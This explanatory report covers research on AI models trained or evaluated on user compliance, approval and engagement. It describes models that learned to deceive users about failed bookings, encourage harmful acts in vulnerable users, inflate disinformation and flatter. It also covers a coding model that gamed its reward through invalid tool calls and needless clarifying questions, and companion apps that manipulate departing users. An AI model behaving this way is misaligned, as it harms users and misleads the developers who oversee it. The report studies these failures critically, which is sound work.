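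GPT-5 mini was right 99% of the time when the experimenters simply asked it which fund was better, so the model's ability was not the problem. User ratings would have given little warning. Investors rated their satisfaction with the advice at 4.08 out of 5 when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms could use unusually low satisfaction as a reason to audit a chatbot, but 3.75 would look respectable to a firm with no other version to compare it with.

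### Does it help to disclose the adviser's interest?

In another version of the fund experiment, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank. The experimenters told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. This made no detectable difference to their choices. Investors chose the better fund 90.0% of the time when the bank's chatbot promoted it and 35.2% of the time when the chatbot promoted the other fund.

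The disclosure didn't say which fund earned the bonus, so an investor who took the warning seriously still couldn't tell which way to correct for it. Investors got the same warning about human advisers, who were less persuasive whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one. With untrained human advisers working for a bonus, 80.1% of investors chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it, and 48.8% chose it when the adviser promoted the worse one.

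Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a more specific disclosure. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

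| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

When labels identified the sponsored books, the share of people who chose one fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Random choice would have produced about 20%. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. Much of the persuasion consisted of disparaging the unsponsored books. The models gave these books shorter, flatter descriptions and added caveats to them far more often, and labeling the sponsored books does not correct unfair descriptions of the others.

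It is less clear whether the readers lost anything by complying. Salvi and colleagues let everyone choose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. In each group, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the persuasion genuinely convinced people, reasoning that those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

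That is reasonable, but a one-dollar test measures benefit only roughly, because it treats a book worth two dollars to someone the same as one worth ten. Most people in every group preferred the dollar, and nobody had read the book yet. The books came from lists of readers' favourites and the sponsored ones were chosen at random, so steering people to one may have done them little harm. A real advertiser would be more likely to pay to promote a book that readers weren't already choosing.

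The experimenters then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they evidently hadn't learned everything they would have wanted to know from the labels. Some people may have changed their minds because they resented learning that they had been in a study of manipulation. Most people who had kept their book at first still wanted it.

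### When "better" depends on the person

In most financial decisions, no fund does best in every market. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2024 experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension pot among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the allocation. They received a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, two of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Both models used the same information.

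Eighty-one per cent of participants revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested amount. So roughly three-quarters of participants complied, at least partly, with whichever advice they received. Those who saw the aggressive advice ended up with higher expected returns and higher risk, but the two groups did not differ detectably in their Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

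A higher-risk pension could suit a 35-year-old with other savings and be a mistake for someone close to retirement. The compliance figures don't distinguish between these cases. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether either recommendation left people better off than their own first attempt would have.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used medical records rather than self-reports to study what patients at a Chinese public hospital did after receiving chatbot advice. During a month with more than 10,000 outpatient visits, they randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines (87.6% of the time for antibiotics), but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time.

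Treatment shifted in the same direction. Among patients who were not offered the chatbot, 87% received a prescription and 23% had a test. Among those who were offered it, the share who received a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower and the share who had a test was 2.7 points higher. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on those who did was probably several times larger.

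These patients were also 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant, and people may stay away for reasons other than being well. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall. The missing prescriptions may have included both unnecessary antibiotics and medicines that people needed.

Compliance is ambiguous in this setting. Patients offered the chatbot said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, but records showed no material change in whether they bought their medicines or completed their tests. A developer could count these patients' influence on prescribing as a success even if the hospital counted the same patients as less compliant.

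### When following does help

The fund experiment also contains the clearest case of people gaining by following an AI system's advice. Among investors who put in smaller amounts, only 28.1% of those choosing on their own picked the fund that would leave them with more money. The share rose to 74.4% when a chatbot promoted that fund, and to 85.6% when the bank's version did.

Bad advice led to worse choices even among investors who mostly chose well on their own. Among those investing larger amounts, 87.7% chose the better fund without help, but only 48.4% did so when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of those who chose correctly without help may have done so out of a habit of looking for the lower percentage fee, which happens to give the right answer for large amounts.

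Across all investors, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than about 55% of the time for its users to choose better than people with no advice. The neutrally presented chatbot picked which fund to promote at random, so it fell just short. Its users made good choices 60.8% of the time on average, compared with 63.7% for people with no advice. The same software, set up to give honest advice, could easily have exceeded 55%. Whether compliance helped users depended on the chatbot's instructions, which they couldn't see.

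Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from specialised investment software. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rossi and Utkus, who found that automated advice services improved investors' diversification and their returns for the risk they took. The gains were larger for people whose investments were poorly diversified at the start. These services often manage the portfolio over time, so their customers need to comply less often than someone who gets a single recommendation from a chatbot.

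A shared goal also helps, because it reduces the incentive to steer people somewhere they don't want to go. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested software that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment, in a trial offered to 5,960 American adults. Independent clinicians judged conversations with two purpose-built versions to be more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's health than those with a basic chatbot, and about equally safe. Users also felt better prepared and more confident about what to ask. The clinicians' ratings measure quality separately from whether users liked the tool or wanted to use it again. However, the clinicians rated the preparation, not the appointment, and users answered the survey before seeing the doctor.

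Getting people to take part doesn't ensure a better result, even when everyone wants the same thing. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a trial by Persell and colleagues in which 333 adults with high blood pressure received either an AI coaching app or a simpler tracking app, along with home monitoring. After six months, the coached group was more confident about controlling its blood pressure. Its systolic pressure was 2 points lower than the other group's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

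*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* includes a year-long trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) that compared an AI-led diabetes prevention programme with one led by human coaches. The AI programme kept more people involved:

| | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
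| Lowered long-term blood sugar by the target amount | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The two programmes had about the same health results, which is good news if the app can reach people who have no coach. More people completed the app programme, but its rate of success on weight or blood sugar was no higher, so judging the programmes by completion would have wrongly suggested that the app worked clearly better. The blood-sugar figures cover only people whose levels were in the prediabetic range at the start.

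## What does a model learn when influence on users is its reward?

Using a completion or compliance rate to train a model, not just to evaluate it, changes the model so that it does more of whatever raises the rate.

Take a health chatbot whose developer trains it on whether users accept its advice. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a user. Its answers are partly random, so similar users get different advice.
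2. The user accepts the advice or rejects it.
3. Software turns the response into a number, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. Training adjusts the model so that answers that scored 1 become more likely and answers that scored 0 become less likely.

The next round starts with the adjusted model. A developer can use approval, such as a thumbs-up, instead of acceptance, or have a preference model predict the score. In each case, training pushes the model to maximise

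E[C(x, y)].

Here x is a user and their message, y is the model's answer, and C is the score for compliance or approval. E is the average over all users and answers.

The formula does not include benefit to the user. If users are equally likely to accept two pieces of advice, training favours neither, even if one leaves them much better off and the other much worse off. If they accept the harmful advice 51% of the time and the helpful advice 50%, training favours the harmful advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, training would push the chatbot towards the design that pressures people.

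Such training doesn't have to do harm. Users may accept an answer more often because it is clearer or fits their situation better, in which case compliance and benefit rise together. The result depends on which ways of raising compliance a model can find, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Why a small group isn't safe

It might seem that a few easily misled users could have little effect on a model that learns from everybody. Whether that is true depends on whether the model can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users approve of flattery even when it harms them, and the rest mostly dislike it:

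| | Approve of an honest answer | Approve of a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users (2%) | 50% | 90% |
| Other users (98%) | 80% | 30% |

If the model has to treat everyone alike, honesty gets 79.4% approval and flattery gets 31.2%. Flattery would get more approval than honesty only if more than about 56% of users were vulnerable.

But if something in the conversation shows which group a user belongs to, the model can flatter the 2% and be honest with everyone else. Approval then rises to 80.2%. The gain is tiny, but approval doesn't fall among the other users, because they still get the answers they like. A smaller group provides fewer training examples, which may slow learning, but flattery still scores highest with that group.

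The harm would also be hard to notice, because average approval has gone up by less than a point and a tester who shows no signs of vulnerability will get honest answers from the chatbot.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this. The experimenters started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers. Other copies of the model rated its answers from 1 to 10 and played the users in all but one setting, where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played them. After each round, the experimenters trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

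They used four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking tickets and tables, with a booking tool that always failed | Not mentioning the failure | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
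| Advice on risky actions, such as trying smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-style conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing, and advised her to watch the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

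The experimenters had arranged for harmful answers to earn high ratings, but the model was not certain to find them. Its answers were almost entirely harmless at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky actions, and the method could discover better-scoring answers only through random variation. Yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The experimenters got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

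Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model would target vulnerable users. They returned to the therapy-style conversations and made only the vulnerable users reward harmful encouragement. Short profiles described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

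The model learned to target vulnerable users even without a description of their character. In a follow-up experiment, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

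In another version, vulnerable users and other users opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. After training, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

Half the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, which makes targeting much easier. When the two groups are the same size, a weak hint of vulnerability is enough. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, with the approval rates in the example above, flattering users who show a hint raises average approval only if the hint is about 60 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A written profile can easily be that informative, but a turn of phrase usually isn't. Small groups therefore have some protection, but they lose it when a chatbot stores detailed information about each user.

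### Safeguards that partly failed

The experimenters first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer think the problem had gone away.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at detecting this, and a real customer might never suspect it.

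Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after the training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training. One would expect this if the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning was no more reliable. When the experimenters had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the text almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

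### How much can simulated users show?

No real person took part in these experiments, and some of the settings are contrived. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up a harmful habit don't reliably enjoy it and then give the chatbot a better rating. Williams and colleagues accept this, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not measure how often it does. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since a few real users who reward harmful answers could be enough. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

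The reply is partly convincing, since some people do want a chatbot to approve of their bad decisions. But simulated users with profiles written for the experiments probably behave more predictably than real users, and training needs a consistent pattern to learn from. The experiments are therefore a good reason to check for targeting in real products, but they don't show how common it is.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

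A year later, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences in three kinds of competition. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose a version. The model trained on the version that most of them chose. In a second method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

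According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model's pitch beat the original model's in 56.3% of contests, which involved no actual sales. The increases in harm, however, are relative changes, mostly from small starting points. For example, the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three extra pitches per thousand.

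The headline results for sales and elections also combine different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from a Llama model trained with the first method, and the 14.0% rise in deception comes from one trained with the second. In the election task, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. The table below uses only results from the second method and pairs each gain with the harm from the same model.

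| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama: misleading pitches | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama: unsupported numbers | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen: unsupported numbers | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama: unsupported numbers | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

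The result for Qwen on social media is the most convincing. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the texts three times, and each time about 1.7% had unsupported numbers before training and about 4.8% after. The sales result is much less convincing. In two of the three checks, exactly the same share of Llama's pitches was misleading before and after training, so the whole 14.0% rise comes from the remaining check.

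The table uses the term "unsupported numbers" because the disinformation test checks for them. One post raised a bombing's death toll from the article's "at least 78" to 80, which is an error, but a less serious one than the word "disinformation" suggests.

Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training on an audience's choices doesn't always reduce honesty. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with short lists of age, sex, education, income and type of area, misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average. But disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

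One result was also checked with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. Only 38 people made these choices, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 925 separate people. Still, it indicates that pitches optimised for a simulated audience can appeal to a real one. Participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and had no chance to discover that a claim was false.

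Simulated audiences can differ from real ones in how they respond to persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how people and simulated listeners change their beliefs during a conversation. On its measure of human-likeness, a human reference scored 80, ordinary language models playing a listener scored 64, and a simulated listener that kept an explicit record of its beliefs scored 81. A model trained to persuade ordinary language models may learn tactics that work only on other models, or miss some that work on people.

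Researchers are nonetheless getting better at training models to persuade. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model to persuade simulated listeners about matters such as healthcare and personal finance. They estimated the listener's beliefs after every turn and used the estimates as a reward. The trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best model without such training.

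### Bargaining for profit

In bargaining experiments, researchers can measure what the other side loses. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had two language models haggle over goods such as rice and soap, with a maximum price for the buyer and a minimum for the seller. They then trained a small Qwen model to make as much profit as possible, without ever rewarding it for deception.

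Training the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gap between the two limits, depending on the training algorithm. With the algorithm that produced the larger increase, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so buyers lost money by agreeing. Another model rated the seller's honesty from 0 to 4, and the rating fell by up to 0.72 after training. Training the buyer for profit also reduced its honesty, but by less.

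This supports El and Zou's broader claim with a different task and reward. But the buyer was also a model, and it paid too much even though it had been told its limit. Most shoppers would be harder to exploit in that way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that the untrained models they tested were already misleading in these negotiations, so training made an existing tendency worse.

### What happens with real people

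*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real people. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with a language model instructed to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also used AI to check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made, and compared a sample of the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

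To make models more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This method selected replies by the same principle as the training loop, but it didn't change the persuading model itself.

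With two open Llama models, the method increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The shift produced by the smaller Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models of the time gained much less, an average of 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar for the software's selection among them to make much difference.

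The loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy is modest, but picking the best of a dozen replies is a weak form of optimization compared with many rounds of training, which can produce replies that the original model would almost never write. Accuracy differed more between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so this comparison can't show that training for influence caused the difference.

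The number of factual claims a model made, true or false, mattered most for persuasion. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Selecting for persuasion favoured replies with more claims, and models that made more claims tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and selection, the model made about 22 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, which is between six and seven false claims. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or about one false claim per conversation.

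If false claims are only a by-product, developers may be able to remove them without making the models much less persuasive. One result in the same study supports this. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations increased the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, though it didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive.

Users are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports further experiments with 6,923 people, using leading models that were instructed to persuade but had no extra training for it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A reward based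 on these people's approval would therefore include almost no penalty for false claims.

The timing of the reward matters too. In the same experiments, the models' effect on opinions was 12.9 points immediately after the conversation but only 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. A reward recorded at the end of a conversation would mostly reflect a change that doesn't last.

It is harder to say whether these participants were worse off. Political opinions have no answer key, and someone who hears 15 true claims and 7 false ones may still have learned something. Accuracy is a useful independent standard, but it measures only part of what people gain or lose.

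### What would make such training harmless?

Training on compliance is safe only if an answer that a user is more likely to accept is also at least as good for that user. This has to be true only of the answers that training might lead the model to give.

User approval is most likely to be good evidence that a chatbot did well when users can judge the answer for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula can see at once whether the formula works. Someone who asks it to book a flight can't tell until later whether the booking failed. If the developer waited until the travel date to ask for a rating, a chatbot that had falsely confirmed the booking would get a very low one. Waiting helps less when the facts never become clear, as with many political claims.

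Another approach is to train the model not to give certain kinds of answer, even if they work. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a trial of a sales chatbot called Javo on 100 commercial websites. Javo learned partly from pairs of replies in real sales conversations, favouring replies followed by progress towards a purchase over those after which the customer stalled or left. That is close to using compliance as the reward. But its training also included 34,000 examples of rules to follow, such as not making claims that aren't in the shop's catalogue or offering unauthorised discounts.

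Websites earned 10.0% more per visitor with Javo than with no chatbot. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2, a leading general-purpose model that had the same sales tools and output filter. Customers returned 4.0% of orders when Javo was available and 4.1% when there was no chatbot, and complaints were no more common with Javo.

The rules seem to have mattered. On a separate test of how well models follow a shop's policies, Javo's original model scored 65%. A version with the sales training but without the rule examples scored 58%, while the full version scored 73%. Leaving the rules out improved Javo's score on a simulated sales test only slightly, from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10. So honesty may make a seller only slightly less effective, which would fit the finding that false claims weren't what made political chatbots persuasive.

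This trial warrants caution. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the study had no public registration or independent statistical review. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than GPT-5.2 but only 10.0% more than no chatbot, which oddly implies that adding GPT-5.2 cut revenue by about 6%, even though only 8% of visitors wrote to it. Return rates are also a rough measure of benefit, since people keep many things they regret buying. The trial excluded age-restricted products, and Javo didn't recommend investments on financial websites, so the trial left out some of the sales that could do the most damage.

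Rules also work only for harms that someone has thought of and can detect. It is easy to check a claim against a catalogue but, as Williams and colleagues discovered, much harder to tell whether a remark about the weather is helpful or is there to stop someone from booking.

Developers can also limit what the model knows about the people whose approval it is rewarded for. When paid evaluators rate answers, the model usually has no information about them, so it can't learn to treat each one differently. This helps prevent the model from targeting individuals, but it can still learn to exploit mistakes that everyone makes. In the booking experiment, none of the customers could see that the tool had failed, so the model could have learned to hide the failure without knowing anything about them.

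## How do AI products use acceptance and approval data?

Chatbots and coding assistants can record how people respond to them, including whether users click a suggestion, keep an edit, tap thumbs up or thumbs down, or come back the next day. Companies can turn these records into a reward for training, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users. They can also use them to choose between versions of a model, however they trained it.

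The usual way to choose between two versions of a product is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of them and compares what they do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots that are already in use, describes running such a test for every model update. The main measures of success are the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a person uses the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of use among people who use it at least once.

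Like the bank chatbot's compliance rate, depth excludes users who have left. Suppose half of a chatbot's users spend 10 minutes a week on it and the other half spend 30, for an average of 20. If a new version annoys the lighter users so much that they all leave, the average rises to 30 minutes, a 50% increase in depth. Breadth would reveal the loss, so it makes sense to report both, though neither measures whether users' time was well spent.

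### Training a coding assistant on its users

Coding is a good place to look for useful acceptance data because programmers can judge much of what an AI model gives them. Cursor's code editor has a built-in model, Composer, that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company trains Composer on the responses of live users. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real users removes the need to simulate them.

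Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from people's interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests whether the new version has become worse at anything. If the results are good, the company releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so people can use several versions in a day.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so it is hard to tell how much difference users would notice. If 80% of edits had stayed before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to just under 82%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which by itself may have put people in a better mood.

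Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a garbled instruction to open a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example containing an invalid call, so Composer wasn't penalized for these. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

The other trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

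A made-up scoring rule shows why both tricks raise Composer's reward. Suppose a good edit scores 1 point, a bad edit scores −1, and anything else scores 0. If Composer has a 30% chance of success on a task, an attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so a broken call or a question scores better. The same is true for every task with less than a 50% chance of success, even if the user would much rather have had an attempt. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under its actual reward the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened.

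### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that this kind of cheating is a bigger risk with live training, since a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that it is also less likely to succeed, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a simulation, where cheating just earns a higher score. They say each trick becomes, in effect, "a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

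The last point is true, but both tricks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. The clarifying questions also don't fit the argument well, because the company says it caught them through monitoring, and the post mentions no complaints from users. Users have little reason to suspect that a clarifying question is a dodge, since good programmers ask questions too.

The argument works better for faults that users notice before the company records their response than for faults like the falsely confirmed bookings in the simulated experiments. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to find out that a program crashes, but a security hole may take months to find. Until then the edit counts as a success, as does code that the user accepted without reading.

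Jackson and colleagues expect future tasks to run for hours in the background, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because users would be judging a finished result. This should help with some faults that are slow to appear, but not with those that appear after the user has approved the result.

Even so, an edit that stays in the code is a fairly good proxy for what the programmer wanted. Programmers chose the task, can run the code, and have their own reasons to remove it if it fails. Few other products have a proxy this close.

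### Hearts and goodbyes

Most conversations have no code to run, so companies that train on them rely more on what people say they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to replies. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers used a million examples to train a preference model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They varied the weight on hearts and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

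| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained on expert annotators' ratings, fell as the weight on hearts rose. The paper's introduction nonetheless describes helpfulness as maintained. It is hard to know how serious a 16% fall is, because such scores have no natural zero.

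The goodbyes are easier to interpret. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply in the training data to have a heart. The model trained with the heaviest weight sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic rest of the day, and it did much the same after each later message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

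Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, defined as still using the chatbot in the second week. A 10-point increase in the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The association was slightly weaker for thumbs up, and thumbs down was associated with lower odds. These correlations may arise because people who already like chatbots both send more hearts and come back more often. Retention is also only a proxy for satisfaction, and the study did not measure whether users were better off.

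The preference model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely send a heart after being refused. Filtering the training data helped little, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to offset the problem. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where it is especially hard to check whether a reply helped the user.

### Training companions to keep people talking

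Training a chatbot to prolong conversations rewards it for delaying goodbyes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early system of this kind at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model that would seem very crude today.

The researchers wanted to predict which replies people would find engaging. Paying people to label millions of replies would have been expensive, so they used what users did next as the label. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user continued the conversation, another if the user didn't press the button to request a different reply, and a third only if both were true. The app sent the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, as in the later experiments on political persuasion. The researchers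 then followed new users for 30 days and compared them with users of the same chatbot without the scoring.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13. The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in users returning a month later, so even two measures of engagement can rank designs differently.

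Labels that count a reply as a success only when the user keeps talking favor replies that draw a departing user back into the conversation. A kind answer to "good night", for example, is almost always labeled a failure because the user is about to leave. Irvine and colleagues didn't report whether their chatbot learned to draw users back, and picking among a few candidate replies would have limited how much it could.

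The researchers assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, which is reasonable for an entertainment app. But they didn't ask whether users were glad they had spent the extra time, or check whether it replaced sleep, work or time with friends.

### What happens when users try to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers classified a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

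On average, 37.4% of replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. It focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a designer's aims affect how an app behaves, though a single app is weak support.

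The audit can't show why the other apps try to keep users from leaving. Their companies may have trained the chatbots on engagement or instructed them to keep people talking, but a language model can also learn possessive lines from fiction. Chai had published its method for training on engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of this behavior among the five. The audit doesn't show whether Chai was still using that method.

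The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to 10 more minutes.

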